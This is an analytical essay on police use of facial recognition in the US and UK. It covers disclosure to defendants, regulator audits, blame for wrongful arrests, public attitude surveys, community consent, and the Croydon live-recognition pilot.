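American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant and could affect the outcome of the case. But when police treat a facial recognition match only as a lead, prosecutors can argue that they aren't using it as evidence and don't need to disclose how it came about. Requiring police to treat matches only as leads is supposed to stop them from relying on a match, but it can also help to conceal that there was one.

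In October 2024, The Washington Post reported on more than 1,000 criminal investigations in which police had used facial recognition. Officers often left it out of their reports, and some wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means". The police department in Coral Springs, Florida, told officers not to mention it in reports. The newspaper also found that fewer than 7% of 186 people arrested in Miami with the technology's help had learned of its use.

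A defendant who does learn about a search may still have trouble getting the details. Willie Lynch, whom police in Jacksonville, Florida, identified with facial recognition after a drug sale, asked for the other photographs the software had returned. A state appeals court upheld his conviction in 2018, partly because he could not show that any of the other people looked like him, though he could hardly have done so without seeing their photographs.

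In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court took the opposite approach. After a 2019 shop robbery, a state intelligence centre searched for a match to an image from the security footage and found none. Detectives then sent the footage to the NYPD, where an officer chose a new still and named Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses picked Arteaga from photo line-ups.

The trial judge refused Arteaga's request for details of the search, but the appeals court reversed that decision. His request included the original and edited probe images, the full candidate list with its scores, the software's error rates, details of the database and the analyst's qualifications. The appeals judges reasoned that, because the technology was so new, nobody could tell whether this material would help the defence until the defence had seen it.

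Arteaga's case shows why the details of a search matter. The first search had found nobody, so his lawyers could have asked whether the image, the database or the software explained the different result. They could also have challenged the officer's choice and the fairness of the line-ups if other candidates had closely resembled the robber. But Arteaga pleaded guilty after almost four years in jail, so no jury heard these arguments.

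The decision binds New Jersey's trial courts but not those in other states. In the *Minnesota Law Review*, Fan (2025) proposes that defendants receive notice and disclosure before trial, and that expert witnesses explain to juries how such identifications can go wrong. Notice is especially important because most criminal cases end in a guilty plea, and a defendant who doesn't know about the search can't weigh its flaws when deciding whether to plead guilty.

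In England and Wales, police must keep material that may be relevant to an investigation, and prosecutors must disclose anything that might reasonably weaken their case or help the defence. A candidate list with several close lookalikes could meet this test if the defendant disputes the identification. But prosecutors cannot assess a list that police have deleted or never told them about, and inspectors found in November 2026 that forces did not always log their searches.

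### The data regulator's audits

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) began auditing police use of facial recognition in 2025, citing the technology's potential for "discrimination and misidentification" (ICO, 2025). The ICO can compel a force to accept an audit, but South Wales and Gwent Police, the first two forces audited, agreed to theirs.

The ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) gives both forces a "high" assurance rating for live and retrospective facial recognition. Auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected selected records and watched demonstrations. But they made six recommendations about live recognition and 11 about retrospective searches. Some documents gave inconsistent periods for keeping data, and others lacked a proper record of when staff had changed them.

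After a mistake, these gaps may leave an investigator unable to tell which version of a policy was in force on the day of the search, and so whether the reviewer broke it. The auditors also found that the forces assessed every retrospective search afterwards and reported the statistics at oversight meetings. If the assessments cover whether each match was correct, they could show how often reviewers accept wrong matches.

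A high rating does not show that reviewers are accurate. The audit examined whether the forces complied with data protection law, including whether their systems were designed to be fair and accurate, but its published summary gives no error rates for the people who compare faces. Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* reports criticism that the summary lacks specifics. In September 2025, the ICO refused a request for the full report (*IC-418086-K1W9*, 2025).

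The ICO's audit of Essex Police, dated 17 March 2026, was also carried out with the force's consent. In Leicestershire, the ICO audited only retrospective searches because the force was not using live recognition, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Leicestershire had used retrospective searches since a trial in 2015, yet auditors told it to document its use of the Police National Database and give its data protection staff suitable technical training. Leicestershire received a "reasonable" rating, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. The ICO adapts each audit to the force, and in its South Wales and Gwent report it warns against comparing results between audits.

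Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the regulator had made 107 recommendations to five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part. Naming a responsible officer in response to the regulator's call for senior oversight would make it harder for a force to blame a mistake entirely on the last person who looked at the match. But the audits cover a force's systems, so they don't determine who was at fault in a particular arrest or whether the person arrested should receive compensation.

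### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the person operating it may take the blame despite having had little control over the system. This protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

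One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but an indicator in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators misread the situation and made it worse, and much of the blame fell on them. She argues that the control room's design had made the mistake more likely.

An officer who makes an arrest based on a facial recognition match may misread the similarity score, and may have had no say in the software, the threshold or the probe image. After the wrongful arrests of Williams and Woodruff, two Detroit police chiefs blamed poor investigative work, which directed attention away from the technology.

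But in most of the known wrongful arrests, the detective had far more control than Elish assumes. Police had about ten months between the facial match and Robert Williams's arrest to ask where he had been during the theft. The Fargo detective could have requested Angela Lipps's bank records. Holding these officers responsible is not scapegoating, because they had the time and authority to make checks that could have exposed the error.

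In Reno, Nevada, a casino's facial recognition system matched a customer, Jason Killinger, to a man it had banned. A police officer named Jager arrested Killinger, although Killinger had identification in his own name. In sworn testimony in January 2026, Jager took full responsibility and accepted that the match required corroboration and that there had been none, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

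Killinger's lawyers nevertheless allege a systemic failure. Both accounts can be true, since an officer can ignore evidence in front of him and also work for a force that never taught him how to treat a match. The distinction matters legally because the city is liable only for its own failings. If a court accepted that Jager alone was to blame, his admission could protect the city much as Elish describes.

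Her argument fits live alerts better than retrospective searches. An officer near a camera van has little time to compare the pictures and, in London, is generally expected to approach the person flagged. But the officer usually has full control over what happens after the stop, including whether to keep questioning someone whose documents show that the alert was wrong.

The person blamed for a wrong identification also isn't always the one who pays for it. The law professor Joanna Schwartz found in *Police Indemnification* (2014) that governments paid about 99.98% of the money plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases against the American police forces she studied. Some officers also escape professional consequences. Dillon's complaint alleges that Jacksonville Beach promoted its lead investigator to corporal after the wrongful arrest.

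When courts grant officers immunity and find no fault in the city's policies, the person who went to jail goes uncompensated. A no-fault compensation scheme could pay that person without first settling how much blame belongs to the analyst, the detective or the force. Discipline would still need to be handled separately, or officers could keep making the same mistake at public expense.

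## Public trust and community consent

A wrongful arrest can damage trust in the police even among people who only hear about it. This matters in Britain because British forces claim to police by consent, meaning their authority depends on public approval and cooperation rather than fear. Passers-by don't individually agree to a live scan, and may not notice the camera until it has scanned them. Police rely instead on the community's consent, which is harder to establish.

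People can support police use of facial recognition without trusting officers to act properly or cooperating with them, for example by reporting a theft or naming someone in a CCTV still. The Police Foundation's *Focus groups on policing and technology* (2026) found that most of the 36 Londoners who took part wanted the police to use more technology, but some saw no point in reporting a stolen phone because they expected the police to do nothing.

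### How the question changes the answer

The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports a survey of 3,920 people in England and Wales that January. It found that 64% supported "the use of facial recognition technology in policing", though only 14% did so strongly, and 11% opposed it. Just a quarter had heard "a lot" or "a fair amount" about police use, so many people were judging something they knew little about.

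The survey also described particular uses and asked whether each was always, usually, sometimes or never acceptable. Acceptance was much higher on these questions, because someone who would accept a search only in a murder case could answer "sometimes". Even among the 306 people who said live recognition of suspects was never acceptable, 54% accepted it for murder when the survey listed individual offences.

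Other surveys asked different questions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond face value* found that in 2019, 49% of people in the UK supported facial recognition in day-to-day policing if there were appropriate safeguards. In Greater London Authority figures for 2022–23, 80% of Londoners supported using live facial recognition to identify serious criminals. In the United States, the Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) asked whether widespread police use of facial recognition would be good or bad for society, and 27% of adults weren't sure.

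| Survey | What people were judging | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Home Office, 2025 | Police use in general | 64% support, 11% oppose |
| Home Office, 2025 | Retrospective search for a suspect | 97% at least sometimes acceptable, 36% always |
| Home Office, 2025 | Live recognition of suspects | 88% at least sometimes acceptable, 24% always |
| Home Office, 2025 | Phone scan | 84% at least sometimes acceptable, 17% always |
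| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2019 | Day-to-day policing, with safeguards | 49% support |
| Greater London Authority, 2022–23 | Live recognition to identify serious criminals | 80% support |
| Pew Research Center, 2021 fieldwork | Widespread police use in the US | 46% good idea, 27% bad idea |

The questions in these surveys differ too much for the results to show that support has risen or that Americans are more sceptical than the British. A force that wants to know whether opinion is changing has to ask the same question repeatedly.

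In the Home Office survey, people who were White, heterosexual or aged 55 and over were more likely to support police use. Opposition was more common among men, graduates, people under 35, and Black and LGB+ respondents. A single figure for "ethnic minorities" would hide differences between groups. In the London survey, support for using live recognition to identify serious criminals was five percentage points below average among Black Londoners and seven points above it among Asian Londoners. Yet Asian respondents to the Home Office survey were more likely than others to say live recognition of suspects is never acceptable.

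A survey can show that a group is less supportive without showing why. The Home Office therefore planned separate engagement with under-represented groups, including people who might not respond to an ordinary consultation. The resulting public dialogue helped inform the government's plan for a new law, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026).

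Longer discussions also give people time to learn about the technology. In 2020, the Ada Lovelace Institute brought together 50 members of the public for 60 hours of workshops on biometrics, where they questioned police strategists, developers and campaigners. The participants called for stronger regulation and an independent oversight body. By the end, they knew far more than most people who walk past a camera, so their views show what informed citizens might accept rather than what the public thinks now.

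### Support that depends on a human decision

The Home Office survey did not measure how much a human decision matters to people. It described live recognition as including an officer who "reviews the match" before approaching anyone, but described a retrospective search only as software alerting an officer to a potential match. More people accepted the retrospective search, but it also does not involve scanning passers-by. To isolate the effect of human review, researchers could remove it from the description shown to half of the respondents.

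Participants in the London focus groups, including those enthusiastic about surveillance, agreed more strongly about keeping a person responsible than about almost anything else. Support fell sharply when they imagined software replacing human scrutiny or becoming the only basis for action. Some worried that officers under pressure would defer to the software, and one asked, "Can the human be trusted?" The groups had 36 participants, so they can't show how common these views are among Londoners.

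In a survey for the ICO, concern that police would rely too heavily on facial recognition was among the strongest predictors of discomfort with it, along with concerns about privacy and civil liberties. An Ipsos poll of 970 adults in February 2026 found strong support for requiring police officers to hold a licence to practise, which suggests that people also want standards for the officers themselves.

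Some people support police use of facial recognition because they expect an officer to catch its mistakes, but forces have rarely measured how often officers do. Support could weaken if these people learned how often reviewers accept a lookalike as a match. A force that wants informed consent would have to publish its reviewers' error rates as well as promise that a person makes the decision.

### Does trust predict support?

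In *Live facial recognition*, Bradford, Yesberg and colleagues (2020) examined why some Londoners accept live recognition and others reject it. They distinguished trust from legitimacy, which is the belief that the police have a right to their power and use it appropriately. Of the 1,092 Londoners they studied, just under 60% found live recognition acceptable, according to the LSE's *Support for increased police powers depends on public trust* (2020).

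Yesberg, Jackson and Bradford (2020) found that concern about privacy was the main factor in people's answers about police use of facial recognition, but that people who trusted the police, and especially those who saw them as legitimate, seemed less troubled by it. Views of the police predicted acceptance much better than worry about crime did. They conclude that trust in the people using the technology matters more than the purpose they use it for.

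The Home Office survey found the same pattern in a larger sample:

| Trust in the police | Support police use of facial recognition |
|---|---|
| Completely | 81% |
| Somewhat | 72% |
| Not very much | 46% |
| Not at all | 30% |

The ICO also found that people with positive views of the police were more comfortable with the technology. The link is therefore fairly well established, but all three surveys measured both attitudes at a single point in time. Trust may make people more accepting of the cameras, or dislike of the cameras may reduce their trust. A third factor, such as age or a bad experience with an officer, could affect both. Researchers would need to survey the same people before and after cameras arrived in their area to separate these explanations.

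The table also shows that roughly four in ten of those with little or no trust in the police still supported the technology, so support for it is poor evidence of trust. Some of these supporters may prefer software to an officer's judgement.

### What officers can do after a mistake

An officer can tell someone why they were stopped, listen to their answer, and admit that the match was wrong. Software can display a reason for an alert or print an apology, but it can't take responsibility for the stop. But in Shaun Thompson's case, officers kept questioning him even though they doubted the match, so he saw the human check as part of what went wrong.

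After a mistaken match, officers can also record the error or obtain a better watchlist photograph. This could spare the person another stop, because the same cameras may flag them again if they resemble someone on the watchlist. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) found that the early British deployments it examined had no clear way for people harmed by facial recognition to get redress.

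Good treatment matters after correct alerts too, since many of them don't lead to an arrest. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, officers using facial recognition stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven, according to the Home Office. Yesberg and colleagues warn that bad encounters with officers damage trust far more than good ones build it. A force could therefore lose trust through rude or unexplained stops even if its software were never wrong.

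Experiments on ordinary policing give mixed evidence that explaining a stop improves people's opinion of the police. *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy* (Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial in Queensland, Australia, that randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations to normal practice or to a script. Officers using the script explained that they had stopped drivers at random, asked for their views and thanked them. These drivers came away with a better opinion of the police. *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015) reports a trial of a similar approach in Scotland, which left drivers less satisfied with the officers than drivers at the comparison sites and did not improve their general trust in the police.

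A random breath test is also easier to explain politely than a facial match. The officer can truthfully tell the driver that nobody suspects them of anything, whereas a person stopped after an alert learns that a computer has matched them to someone the police want. Neither trial tested whether an apology repairs the damage after a mistaken stop.

### Consulting residents

Police can consult residents before putting up cameras, as well as explain themselves afterwards. During the early London trials, the city's independent policing ethics panel said the Metropolitan Police should set out how it would engage with Londoners as a condition of continuing (Greater London Authority, *Independent panel delivers report on police's use*). In 2019 the panel set five conditions for further use, including that the benefits to public safety must outweigh any public distrust and that operators must understand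 that they are accountable (Greater London Authority, *Ethics Panel sets out future framework for facial recognition software*, 2019).

Public consultation has often fallen short. The Metropolitan Police said that most residents and councillors in the London borough of Lewisham supported its deployments there, but Computer Weekly found that there had been little direct consultation with residents and that councillors still had concerns. Hau-Yu Tam, a Green councillor, told the publication that "what people support is safer streets", which does not necessarily mean they support live facial recognition. In recent London polling reported in Jaffer's *Londoners wary of live facial recognition rollout*, 72% of respondents wanted the public to have a say in how police use the technology.

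Liberty wants police to give at least 14 days' public notice of a live deployment unless the need is urgent, Computer Weekly reports. Notice would give residents time to object and let people avoid the cameras, but it would also help wanted people stay away. Police could reduce this problem by consulting on an area and a set of rules in advance, without announcing the date of each operation.

Local boards can ask questions that a person who has been stopped cannot, such as why a force keeps returning to one neighbourhood. Their value depends on their expertise, access to records and power to refuse permission. The Minderoo Centre found that the ethics body overseeing South Wales Police's trials had no independent human rights experts. In a 2026 report published by the London Assembly, Assembly member Zoë Garbett called for an immediate end to live facial recognition, and for public assessments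 of bias in watchlists, locations and tactics. Without that information, a board can do little more than comment on decisions the police have already made.

Closer contact with residents does not reliably increase trust either. In *A field experiment on community policing and police legitimacy*, Peyton, Sierra-Arévalo and Rand (2019) randomly chose homes in New Haven, Connecticut, for short, friendly visits from police officers. Residents' attitudes to the police improved and were still better three weeks later. But Blair, Weinstein and colleagues (2021) tested community policing, including public meetings, in six countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America and found no improvement in trust, which they attributed partly to a lack of resources and frequent transfers of officers. These experiments did not involve facial recognition, and a friendly visit is different from asking residents to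 approve cameras, but the results suggest that a few meetings are unlikely to change much if nothing happens afterwards.

### The Croydon pilot

Police argue that catching dangerous people builds confidence better than any meeting. The focus groups partly support this, since several participants had stopped expecting the police to act on everyday crime. A victim who sees an arrest may be more willing to report the next offence, and the arrest can protect people the suspect might otherwise have harmed.

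The main British example is a six-month pilot in Croydon, which put cameras at either end of North End, a pedestrianised shopping street. It led to 173 arrests, including those of people wanted for kidnap and rape. Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same period a year earlier, and offences linked to violence against women and girls were 21% lower, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. In the force's *100 arrests following new live facial recognition pilot in Croydon*, the borough's elected mayor, Jason Perry, said the pilot was "helping to make our streets safer".

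The arrests are good evidence that the cameras helped officers find wanted people. The fall in crime is much weaker evidence that the cameras reduced crime, because other things also changed between the two years. To estimate the cameras' effect, a researcher would need a similar area without them:

estimated effect = change in crime in Croydon − change in crime in the comparison area

If crime in a similar town centre fell by 6% over the same period, Croydon's additional fall would be 4.5 percentage points, and even that might have another cause. Police tend to put cameras where crime is unusually high, and unusually high figures often fall the following year without any intervention. Some offenders may have moved to nearby streets. Recorded crime can also fall because fewer victims report it, so lower figures do not prove greater public confidence.

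The cameras were on only when officers were on the street, according to the IET's *Facial recognition pilot in South London leads to 100 arrests*. The effect of the cameras is therefore hard to separate from the effect of extra officers. One arrest every 35 minutes also implies that the cameras ran for only about 100 hours, or 2% of the six months. The cameras could still have reduced crime at other times by taking offenders off the streets or deterring them, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that they did.

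Arrests are an incomplete measure of success too. Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026) reports that live facial recognition in the borough had led to 249 arrests since the start of 2024, and that 193 people had been charged or cautioned. It concludes that the cameras failed to identify a criminal in almost a quarter of cases, but that doesn't follow, because police may have arrested the right person without enough evidence to charge them, or may still be investigating.

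None of these figures measures trust. To find out whether the pilot increased confidence, the force would need to survey residents of Croydon and a comparison area before and after the pilot, asking whether they would report a crime or act as a witness. In January 2026 the force promised to evaluate the pilot's effectiveness. In June it announced that similar cameras would come to the West End and Soho by the end of the year, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*.

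Results elsewhere may be less persuasive. The British Transport Police told Jaffer that it had caught no serious offenders in six months of its station trial, partly because it looked only for people wanted for more serious crimes. Some focus group participants said they wanted real cases as well as statistics, but residents can't judge whether the benefits are worth the intrusion if a force publicises only its successes.

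### When every match is right

Privacy International (2026) argues that people who know they are under surveillance may change their behaviour, avoid certain groups or stay away from protests. Even an accurate system can cause this harm, because people may avoid a demonstration where it would identify them. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports a law allowing police to use live facial recognition but calls the technology intrusive and in direct conflict with fundamental rights.

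The Home Office survey asked people whether live recognition would affect whether they entered a public area. Two-thirds said it would make no difference, and 8% said they would be more willing to go. Another 17% would consider avoiding the area or spending less time there, and 4% would avoid it completely. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they would stay away. The ethics panel's earlier London survey found that young people and ethnic minorities were more likely to say this, according to The Independent's *'Death knell' for facial recognition*.

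If 4% of potential visitors had stayed away from the Croydon cameras, there would have been about 20,000 fewer visits during the pilot, or more than 100 for each arrest. This is only an illustration, because people don't always do what they say in surveys, and many would not have known about the cameras. Counting pedestrians on days with and without cameras would give a better estimate.

A majority can approve of live facial recognition while a minority bears most of the burden, so a high approval rating does not show that a particular community has consented. Supporters can point out that most people don't mind the technology and that a few feel safer, but the people most likely to avoid the cameras include members of groups that already have less confidence in it and may face more false alerts. A force would need to ask the people who live, work and protest where it plans to put the cameras,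 and be prepared to change its plans if they object.
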